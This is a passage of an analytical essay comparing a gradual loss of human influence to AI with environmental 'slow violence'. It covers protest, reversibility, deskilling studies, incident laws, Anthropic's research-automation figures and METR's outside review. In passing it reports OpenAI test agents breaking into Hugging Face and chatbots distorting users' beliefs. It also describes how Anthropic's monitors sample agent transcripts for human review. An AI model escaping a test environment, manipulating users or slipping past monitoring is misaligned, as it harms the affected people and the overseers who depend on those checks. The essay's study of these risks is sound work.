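Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, both treat the public as onlookers. Their scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse, but hardly any in which people get angry and push back. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms, and in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s farmworkers destroyed threshing machines. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI.

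Jedlička also doubts that a loss of influence would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. People in a country where AI spread slowly could see what had happened in one where it spread quickly, while residents of a single polluted town usually have no such comparison.

This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would notice the loss, but a weaker one to the idea that people couldn't stop it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. The screenwriters could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios very little. Protest would therefore work best early, when most people had not yet lost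 much and so had little reason to join.

Davidson thinks the slow pace is an advantage because people would understand the problem better as it developed and could use powerful AI to help solve it. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later. This assumes that people would use the extra time. With leaded petrol, they mostly didn't. Years after Patterson had shown that lead levels were unnatural, worldwide use of leaded petrol was still near its peak. Davidson could reply that Patterson had no AI to help him persuade governments. But the delay came partly from companies that profited from lead, and companies that profit from automation would also have AI to help them.

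### How similar is it to slow violence?

The table compares Nixon's typical cases with a gradual loss of influence to AI, assuming that it happens roughly as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

| Feature | Slow violence | Gradual loss of influence to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | None, or one long before most of the injuries | None needed |
| Culprit | Often known, but hard to link to a particular injury | Many companies, officials and customers, each contributing a little |
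| Victims | Mainly poor people with little political influence | Almost everyone, including professionals and officials |
| Type of harm | Illness, death or the loss of land and water | Less say over decisions, perhaps with no physical injury |
| Delay | Years to generations | Probably years |
| Dispersal | Across borders and generations | Across jobs, institutions and countries |
| Baseline | Often no record of earlier conditions | Adults remember earlier conditions, but influence is hard to measure |
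| Reversibility | Sometimes physically impossible | Possible on paper, perhaps not in practice |

The strongest similarity to slow violence is that there may be no single event for journalists to report, no day on which people lost control. A company might stop replacing employees who retire, or a minister might start accepting an AI system's draft laws with fewer changes, and neither would announce that humans had lost influence.

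The culprit could be even harder to identify than in most of Nixon's cases. People knew that the United States had bombed the Marshall Islands and that chemical companies had made DDT. If millions of managers and customers each choose a slightly cheaper service, there may be nobody to sue. Davidson's alternative, in which a few owners end up with most of the power, would be more like Nixon's cases in this respect.

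The victims would be very different. In Freetown, officials could ignore Daisy because she had little money and few political connections. The people who lose influence to AI could include lawyers, journalists and economists, whom editors already know. In a newspaper column, *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik writes that he used to believe AI could do analytical work but that judgment and imagination would remain human. He gave a chatbot a difficult problem that White House economists might have to solve, a national shortage of carers for elderly and disabled people. It produced a memo proposing federal grants, changes to carers' pay and a visa program, with the costs worked out, and added a political strategy he hadn't asked for.

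Rodrik noticed AI becoming able to match much of his work and could publish his account of it, which almost none of the victims Nixon describes could do. But he still has his job and his column, so he is describing a threat to his influence more than the loss of it.

The faster pace should also make the loss easier to see. If the change takes ten years, most adults will remember how things were before, so generational amnesia can't explain much. But people can get used to a change faster than that. Moore and colleagues found that Americans judged the weather mainly against the previous two to eight years, and people might similarly come to see it as normal for AI to decide who gets a loan.

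Memory is also less useful when people don't know how much influence they had. A photograph can show the size of a fish caught in 1956, but no photograph shows how much ordinary citizens influenced the government that year. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lost. If ordinary people had little influence before AI, a loss caused by AI would be hard to detect.

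The word "violence" also fits poorly, because losing a say in how a bank or ministry works doesn't physically injure anyone. It could lead to injury later if institutions stopped providing what people need to live, but many people could lose influence without ever getting ill. "Slow harm" is a better description, at least for those who think losing influence is bad in itself.

### Could people take their influence back?

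Some damage from slow violence is physically irreversible, or close to it, because plutonium decays extremely slowly and extinct birds don't return. A loss of influence to AI seems easier to undo if a parliament can vote to put people back in charge and have that decision carried out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority can survive after people's effective influence has disappeared, so a vote might not be enough. It defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have also lost every realistic way of restoring their influence.

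Suppose a government hands its pension system to AI and lets the human staff retire over fifteen years. Parliament keeps the legal right to switch the AI off. But by then there may be nobody left who knows how to calculate the payments, which millions of people need every month. Parliament would have gradually lost any realistic option of switching the AI off, even though the law hadn't changed.

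The people who depend on the pension system may not find out that they have lost this choice until they try to use it. In this respect, a loss of influence could be harder to see than many kinds of pollution. A scientist can test a river for a chemical without cleaning it up, but the surest way to test whether people could run the pension system again is to let them run it for a while.

### What did people notice in 2026?

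Events in 2026 provide an early test of whether people notice this kind of change. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Unlike slow harm, the breach happened over a few days and had a known victim, and investigators could identify which company's agents were responsible. An event like that gives reporters a story and officials something specific to investigate.

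But gradual change got attention as well. AI workers had signed open letters about the technology's risks, and Jedlička describes early resistance to job losses and other effects of AI, with actions ranging from union bargaining to hunger strikes. In October, CBS News published an article about gradual disempowerment, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), which quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". The editors thought the idea was worth reporting even though they evidently expected it to be new to most readers.

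So gradual automation wasn't invisible in 2026, perhaps partly because the companies responsible had an incentive to publicize it. The makers of leaded petrol wanted people to believe that nothing was wrong, while an AI company can attract customers and investors by saying how much human work its models can do. That incentive may also make its claims less reliable.

Much of this attention was on what AI could do or the jobs it might take, rather than on how much influence people had lost. Suppose AI does a quarter of a company's research. If humans still set the goals and check the results, they may have lost very little influence. They would have lost much more if they approved whatever the AI proposed because they no longer understood it. AI's share of the work would be a quarter in both cases, so that figure can't show how much influence people have lost.

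The breach may also have drawn attention to a problem other than the gradual loss of human influence. Agents that break out of a test are an obvious security failure, and a company can respond by isolating them better. But the changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues don't require an AI to break out of anything. A company could fix every weakness the attack exposed and still hand over decisions to AI at the same rate, just as a factory can follow stricter rules about spills and still leak every day.

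It is harder to say whether the breach got more attention than the gradual change. A comparison would need counts of articles about each, like those MeCCO keeps for climate change. It would also have to separate articles about people losing influence from the much larger number about AI taking jobs.

### People whom AI can't see

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) describe a different kind of invisibility, that of people whom AI systems would fail to see, whether or not anyone noticed the harm. They argue that as AI increasingly decides who gets credit, insurance, contracts and public services, it will favor people who are "machine-legible", meaning they have a stable identity, traceable transactions and work that a computer can measure. Many informal workers and small producers in Africa, Latin America and South Asia have none of these.

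Suppose a woman sells vegetables for cash at a market, and an AI system rejects her loan application because it finds no records of her income. With the loan, she could have bought a refrigerator or supplied a supermarket, and either would have created records for her next application. Each refusal therefore makes the next one more likely, even though she may be an excellent borrower and no machine has replaced her.

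The vegetable seller's problem resembles Daisy's in Freetown, where a regulator that accepts only official readings can't take account of what residents know. It differs from gradual disempowerment because AI would only have to control access to something she needed, without doing her job or becoming more capable than people. She would also be among the first to lose out, at a point when Rodrik would probably still have a column.

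Lechuga López and Lara argue for their hypothesis without testing it, and acknowledge that AI could have the opposite effect by giving people in remote places cheap access to expert advice. A lender might also use AI to assess borrowers without formal records, for instance from their mobile phone payments. Lechuga López and Lara think the most plausible outcome is a worse version of today's inequality, in which exclusion gradually becomes normal without a "clear rupture".

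### The water and electricity behind a chatbot

Some writers already apply Nixon's term to AI, but they mean its environmental effects. In *Environmental Slow AI*, Utz (2026) argues that generative AI causes slow violence through the energy, water and hardware it uses. Users see only a chat window, while the data center, its cooling system and the factories that made its chips are elsewhere. Some of the damage will fall on people who aren't yet born. She cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 consumed 6 percent of the water supply of West Des Moines, Iowa, in one month.

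The environmental harm from running AI fits Nixon's definition much better than a loss of influence does, because it involves pollution and scarce water, and power plant exhaust can make people ill. It is also a separate issue, since AI could run entirely on clean energy and still leave people with no influence.

Utz proposes showing users how much energy and water each request uses, as food labels show calories. She also wants chatbots to give shorter answers when those are enough, delete stored images that nobody chose to keep, and pause before tasks that use a lot of resources. These changes would let people see some of this use when they could avoid it.

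She recognizes that this approach could shift responsibility from companies to their customers. A label might also have the wrong effect, because the figure for one request is usually tiny. A user could read an accurate figure and conclude that the request made no difference, as a driver might about a single car's exhaust. The company could instead publish the total for each data center, which people living nearby could compare with their own water supply.

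## Can people lose influence while their lives grow more comfortable?

Ecologists have faced a similar question, because people around the world became steadily better off on average in the fifty years before 2005, even as ecosystems deteriorated. People depend on ecosystems for food, clean water and protection from floods, so that deterioration should have made their lives worse. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study, found in 2005 that 15 of the 24 benefits of ecosystems it examined were in decline.

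### The environmentalist's paradox

Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010), in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*, tested four explanations for this.

Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues rejected the explanation that well-being was really falling and researchers had measured it badly. The assessment had relied on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. They looked for other measures that might show a decline, and for losses among the poor that an average could hide. They found a few bad signs, such as more people displaced by war. But child survival and literacy had improved, extreme poverty had fallen, and by many measures poor and rural populations were gaining as fast as rich and urban ones, or faster.

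Another possibility is that food matters more to people than the other benefits of nature. The evidence supported this, since the production of grain, meat and fish had grown faster than the population. But there was too little data to tell how much the loss of the other benefits had harmed people. Locally, the harm could be great. In Thailand, turning a small area of mangrove forest into shrimp farms increased the total value of the coast, but clearing more reduced it, because mangroves also provide flood protection and a habitat for fish.

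Technology might also have made people less dependent on nature, but the researchers found that people were using more of it, even though they were using it more efficiently. For example, carbon emissions per dollar of output fell by 1.3 percent a year, but the world economy grew by about 3.2 percent a year, so total emissions still rose by almost 2 percent a year.

Finally, the harm might not have arrived yet. Canada's cod fishery collapsed in the early 1990s after centuries of overfishing, and the cod had not recovered after almost twenty years without fishing. But such cases are regional, and nobody knows how long a global delay would last. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues called the evidence mixed and concluded that none of the four explanations fully resolves the paradox.

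The reasons given for rejecting the measurement explanation are less convincing for a loss of influence. The assessment defined well-being to include freedom of choice and action, which the Human Development Index doesn't measure. Many other measures of well-being have risen and fallen with the index, but that may not continue if machines produce most of the income.

The researchers also left out any index of well-being that counted natural resources, because a loss of nature would then have reduced well-being by definition. The same precaution is useful when we consider influence. If we define a good life as one with influence over institutions, comfort can never make up for losing it, but that won't persuade anyone who doubts the value of influence.

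### Mild despotism and the kind master

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville warned of a government that would provide for its citizens' security and pleasures and manage their main concerns for them. He called its power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a parent's authority, except that it would not aim to prepare people for adulthood. The citizens would still vote, and could console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. But Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up running their own affairs would be good at choosing who ran them.

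Since 1840, governments have come to provide much of people's pensions, schooling and health care, and in many of the same countries far more people can now vote. So being looked after doesn't necessarily make people politically helpless. Tocqueville's point that people can lose the habit of making decisions is harder to dismiss.

Comfortable people may also stop wanting what they have lost. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive, and thought people usually don't notice the change. Amartya Sen gave an example from Singur, near Calcutta, where a 1944 survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, who were generally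 much more deprived. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little.

Critics can misuse this idea by dismissing anyone's contentment as the result of adapted preferences. In Singur, a doctor could have checked the widows' health. Without such a check, contentment isn't evidence of harm. The fox also couldn't reach the grapes, while someone who gives her tax return to an AI system can usually still do it herself. Her contentment is more suspect if she later loses that option and then decides she never wanted it.

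The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit makes an argument that doesn't depend on people's preferences having adapted. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master might do whatever he likes for his whole life, but only because the master lets him. By this standard, a person could be rich, healthy and satisfied and still be unfree.

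Pettit's theory fits some versions of the AI problem better than others. He insists that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate people, and that a system can't. If a few owners of AI companies could cut off everyone else's income, they would dominate people in his sense. It is less clear that anyone would be dominating people if every company and ministry were only trying to keep up with its competitors.

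### What has a rich and contented person lost?

Suppose a woman's income doubles because of AI. The courts protect her property, and she votes in fair elections. An AI system handles her taxes, her investments and her letters to officials better than she did, and she can switch it off whenever she likes. She says she is happier. It isn't obvious that she has lost anything.

Her influence was probably tiny to begin with, since one vote almost never decides a national election. The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant argued in 1819 that citizens of ancient city-states had a real share in power, while each citizen of a large modern country has too little influence to notice and gets more out of private life. If the woman agrees with Constant, critics who tell her she has been harmed are replacing her values with their own.

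This argument is convincing for one person who can change her mind, but less so when millions of people make the same choice, because the laws that protect her depend on someone having a reason to keep and enforce them. One citizen can safely ignore politics as long as enough others don't. Constant himself warned that people absorbed in their private lives might give up their share of political power too easily.

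Sen's work on famine suggests why that share of influence is worth having. He observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, and argued that governments facing elections and public criticism have a strong reason to prevent one. In most years this influence seems to do nothing, but when famine threatens, it protects even people who never vote.

Other critics think Pettit exaggerates the problem of the kind master. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes very little freedom away. Suppose the woman has a 1 percent chance each year of having her income cut off by whoever controls it, and could do nothing about it. Over 50 years, the chance of this happening at least once is 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50). If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, the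 50-year chance would be only 0.05 percent, and many people would reasonably accept that risk in exchange for twice the income.

Nobody knows what the real figure would be, and it might increase over time if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, institutions treat people well partly because they need them. So the opposing view depends heavily on whether legal protection would last once the people it protects had little influence.

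### A thousand and one letters to the council

Consent is also less reassuring than it seems, because each person consents only to her own choice. Suppose 1,001 residents of a town regularly write to the council about planning applications. Each can delegate the writing to an AI system and save time worth 10 to her. But each time councillors learn that another resident's letters come from software, they pay slightly less attention to everyone's letters. Each resident who delegates therefore makes each of the other 1,000 worse off by 0.02, a total loss of 20.

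A resident gains 10 by delegating, whatever the others do. She also costs the others 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 in total, though none of them would notice a loss of 0.02. If everyone delegates, the result for each resident is:

10 − (1,000 × 0.02) = −10

Suppose the town publishes a well-being index that counts the time saved but not the lost influence. The table shows what happens as more residents delegate.

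| Residents who delegate | Result for each who delegates | Result for each who doesn't | Average according to the index | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 251 | +5 | −5.02 | +2.51 | −2.51 |
| 501 | 0 | −10.02 | +5.00 | −5.00 |
| 751 | −5 | −15.02 | +7.50 | −7.50 |
| 1,001 | −10 | (nobody left) | +10 | −10 |

The index rises by exactly as much as the average resident loses. Until about half the town has delegated, the residents who delegate are better off than before, and only those who still write their own letters are worse off. If they complained, their neighbors could easily dismiss them as old-fashioned.

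If only one resident starts writing her own letters again after everyone has delegated, she also does worse, going from −10 to −20. None of the residents agreed to this overall result when she chose to delegate her own letters. They would all be better off with a rule against delegating, and might vote for one.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If each delegation harmed each of the others by less than 0.01, everyone would be better off when the whole town delegated. The example shows that people can end up worse off through choices that each of them is right to make, and that an index can fail to reflect the loss. It doesn't show that AI will cause such a loss.

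### Conversations that people rated highly

Some evidence suggests that people like AI conversations that could weaken their control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

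On one account, a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The account's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might tell her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into a judgment that gives the forest less weight than she really does, or it might write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

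A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

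The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

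The severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate in the ratings could matter a lot. If Claude wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. In tests, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

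Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Thumbs up were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But they were much less common than average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret. Users seem to have rated harmful conversations favorably unless they recognized the harm.

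Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that comfort can hide a loss of influence, but most people never press either button, and those who do may not be typical. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

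The ratings could matter more if companies used them to train their models. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic trains to judge which answers are better, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. On these prompts, choosing the answers it preferred didn't greatly change the share that were disempowering.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Losing a skill doesn't always disempower people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, make their own judgments or act on their values. Losing the ability to spot a dangerous growth during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, is more likely to meet that test, because a doctor without that ability can't easily tell what an AI system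 has missed.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

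Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, on days when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

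But the doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients when the AI was on, a lower rate than before they had it. An analysis of 20 randomized trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 points, so a rate of around 36 percent would have been less surprising. The doctors might have become less careful even with AI, or something else might have changed, such as their workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers filled the free places from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

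A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

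| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. Their result for experienced doctors is compatible with a small decline, but not one as large as in Poland, if the two measures of detection are comparable. However, the inexperienced doctors performed fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and they may have improved through practice.

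The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a "reassuring signal", though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may naturally improve over that long. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

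None of this research measures people's influence over a bank, a council or a government. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people working with AI outcompete people working without it, and the work they do with AI reflects values that aren't quite their own, the economy and culture could gradually drift away from what people want. But they studied single conversations and didn't test this.

The colonoscopy studies are even less relevant to the question. A doctor could lose some skill while the hospital kept full control over when to use AI. People could also lose influence without losing any skills, if institutions no longer needed those skills.

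## What would make a gradual loss of influence to AI visible?

Laws on AI mostly require companies to report incidents, and a gradual loss of influence may happen without any. To see it, people would probably need regular measurements that start before much has changed. A few useful measurements exist, but none tracks influence directly.

### What counts as an incident?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, both require serious incidents to be reported to the authorities. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects incident reports from the public.

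| Source of the definition | What counts | Who reports it | Could a gradual loss of influence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | An incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Companies that supply high-risk systems or the most powerful general models | Only if it also caused one of these harms |
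| SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Frontier developers | Almost certainly not |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Anyone, subject to the editors | Single cases might, but not the overall loss |

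The European definition is the broader of the two legal ones. If an AI system wrongly stopped someone's benefits, that could count as an incident because it could breach a fundamental right. But if a ministry lets AI draft more of its decisions each time an official retires, and nothing malfunctions or breaks the law, it has no incident to report, even if eventually no one there understands the decisions. The Act defines "systemic risk" more broadly, to include effects on "society as a whole". A company could therefore consider gradual disempowerment in a risk assessment and still never have an incident to report.

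SB 53 excludes slow harm almost explicitly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". If AI systems did $5 million of damage at each of 1,000 companies over ten years, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. Parts of the law also exclude some sudden events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which would not count as a loss of control because it injured nobody.

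The AI Incident Database has entries for Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, so a harm can qualify even if it unfolded over years. But somebody must first connect the harm to a particular system. The entries also rely heavily on news reports, so the database usually omits harms that reporters miss.

Adding "loss of human influence" to these definitions wouldn't help much, because a company would still have no specific day on which to report it. American pollution law handles gradual harm better. After the Bhopal disaster, Congress passed a law in 1986 that requires companies to report sudden releases of dangerous chemicals and, separately, to disclose how much they release each year. Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade, although companies estimated their own figures and may have changed how they counted.

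A similar law for AI could require annual figures whether or not anything had gone wrong. Without one, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

### How much of its own research does Anthropic leave to Claude?

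Anthropic released figures of this kind in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

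Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI and the lack of a standard method.

A share like this can also rise without people handing over any of their work. Suppose a laboratory does 100 equally important tasks and AI leads one of them. The next year, people do the same 99 tasks, but AI also leads 34 new ones that nobody previously had time for. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 percent.

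Anthropic's figures on supervision are closer to a measure of influence. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks each action before it happens, and a second system reviews the transcripts afterwards. The second system flags one or two in every 1,000, or about 100,000 a week, and passes the 50 most urgent to people. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see roughly one in every one to two million this way. This may be adequate if the second system picks the right 50, which people could check by reading a random sample of the rest.

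An internal study that Anthropic published in October suggests that it is becoming difficult for people to read what Claude produces. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' total working hours passed those of human staff in March 2026, but that agents spent about 80 percent of their sessions waiting for a person to respond. The Russian news article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. Anthropic's study also found that junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026, but the company was growing and reorganizing at the time, so AI may not be the only reason.

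The agents' waiting shows that people were still necessary, or at least that the agents still stopped for them. If the waiting time falls, the agents may have become more reliable, or people may have started approving work without reading it. To tell which, Anthropic would need to record how much of the work people read, as well as how long the agents wait.

### An outside review with most of the evidence removed

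METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But it found that researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, so faster progress doesn't necessarily mean people had less say over the research.

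The choice of baseline matters here too. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR warns that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If a more normal rate would have been 1.5 times as high, recent progress was only about 1.3 times as fast as normal (1.9/1.5).

People outside Anthropic would have had trouble seeing any of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and its rate had not otherwise changed. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

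Even after the review, readers have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said that publishing the details might show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but redaction still lets the company decide what the public can see, as the US government did with its records of the Marshall Islands tests. The post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests sharing the most sensitive metrics only with governments or outside auditors.

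Polling employees is no substitute for measuring how much AI speeds up a company's work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Employees were estimating their own speed, not the company's, and they put little effort into their answers.

A company can also set a threshold in advance, so that a gradual change produces a definite event when a measurement crosses it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A threshold is much less useful if the public learns months later that a company may have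 crossed it.

### Young workers and labor's share of income

Employment figures cover far more people than one company's index does. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers in jobs exposed to AI, where it can do much of the work, with workers in other jobs. In August 2025 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. By August 2026 the gap had grown to 19 percent.

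A relative gap doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared. If employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 81 while employment in other jobs stays at 100, the gap is 19 percent. It is also 19 percent if exposed jobs stay at 100 and the others grow to about 123.

The cause is also disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut back anyway. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, which rules out causes that affected all of a firm's staff equally. But a firm short of money might stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring receptionists, even if it has never used AI.

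Other studies in 2025 found little disruption. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found little sign in government surveys that workers exposed to AI were doing worse than others. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than when computers and the internet spread. These results don't necessarily contradict Stanford's, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labor force. The results also predate the models of 2026, and such statistics always describe the past. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes a researcher who makes this point about recent progress in software engineering.

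Losing entry-level jobs could reduce human influence later, even though entry-level workers have little influence over their employers now. Today's trainee accountant could be checking an AI system's accounts in twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace. If they are right, an employment gap among young workers could be an early sign that fewer people will later be able to take the work back.

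Labor's share of income is the portion of an economy's output that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed at around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, had fallen to about 54 percent by late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of that decline happened before chatbots were in use, and economists have blamed trade, the growing market power of large companies and other causes. Someone who measures the change from 1947 could therefore blame AI for losses it didn't cause, but if they start from 2026, they could take an already low share as normal.

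Labor's share of income can also fall while workers get richer. If wages rise from 60 to 70 and total income rises from 100 to 200, the share drops from 60 to 35 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP, separately from labor and other capital. But AI's share of spending could be much smaller than its share of the work. Suppose people do half of an economy's work for $50 billion, and AI does the other half for $5 billion. AI would then account for only about 9 percent of the spending.

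### Who decides what the government does?

There is no established measure of how much ordinary people influence public decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services, and how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They also suggest tracking how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. Complexity is a poor guide on its own, because tax codes were hard to read long before AI, and a chatbot might help citizens understand them.

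Researchers could repeat the study by Gilens and Page, which compared what Americans wanted with what the government did. Its data end in 2002, so a new study could provide a more recent baseline. But the results would be misleading if AI changed what people wanted. If a government's AI system persuaded most citizens to support whatever ministers had already decided, policy would match public opinion almost perfectly, and citizens would appear more influential than ever.

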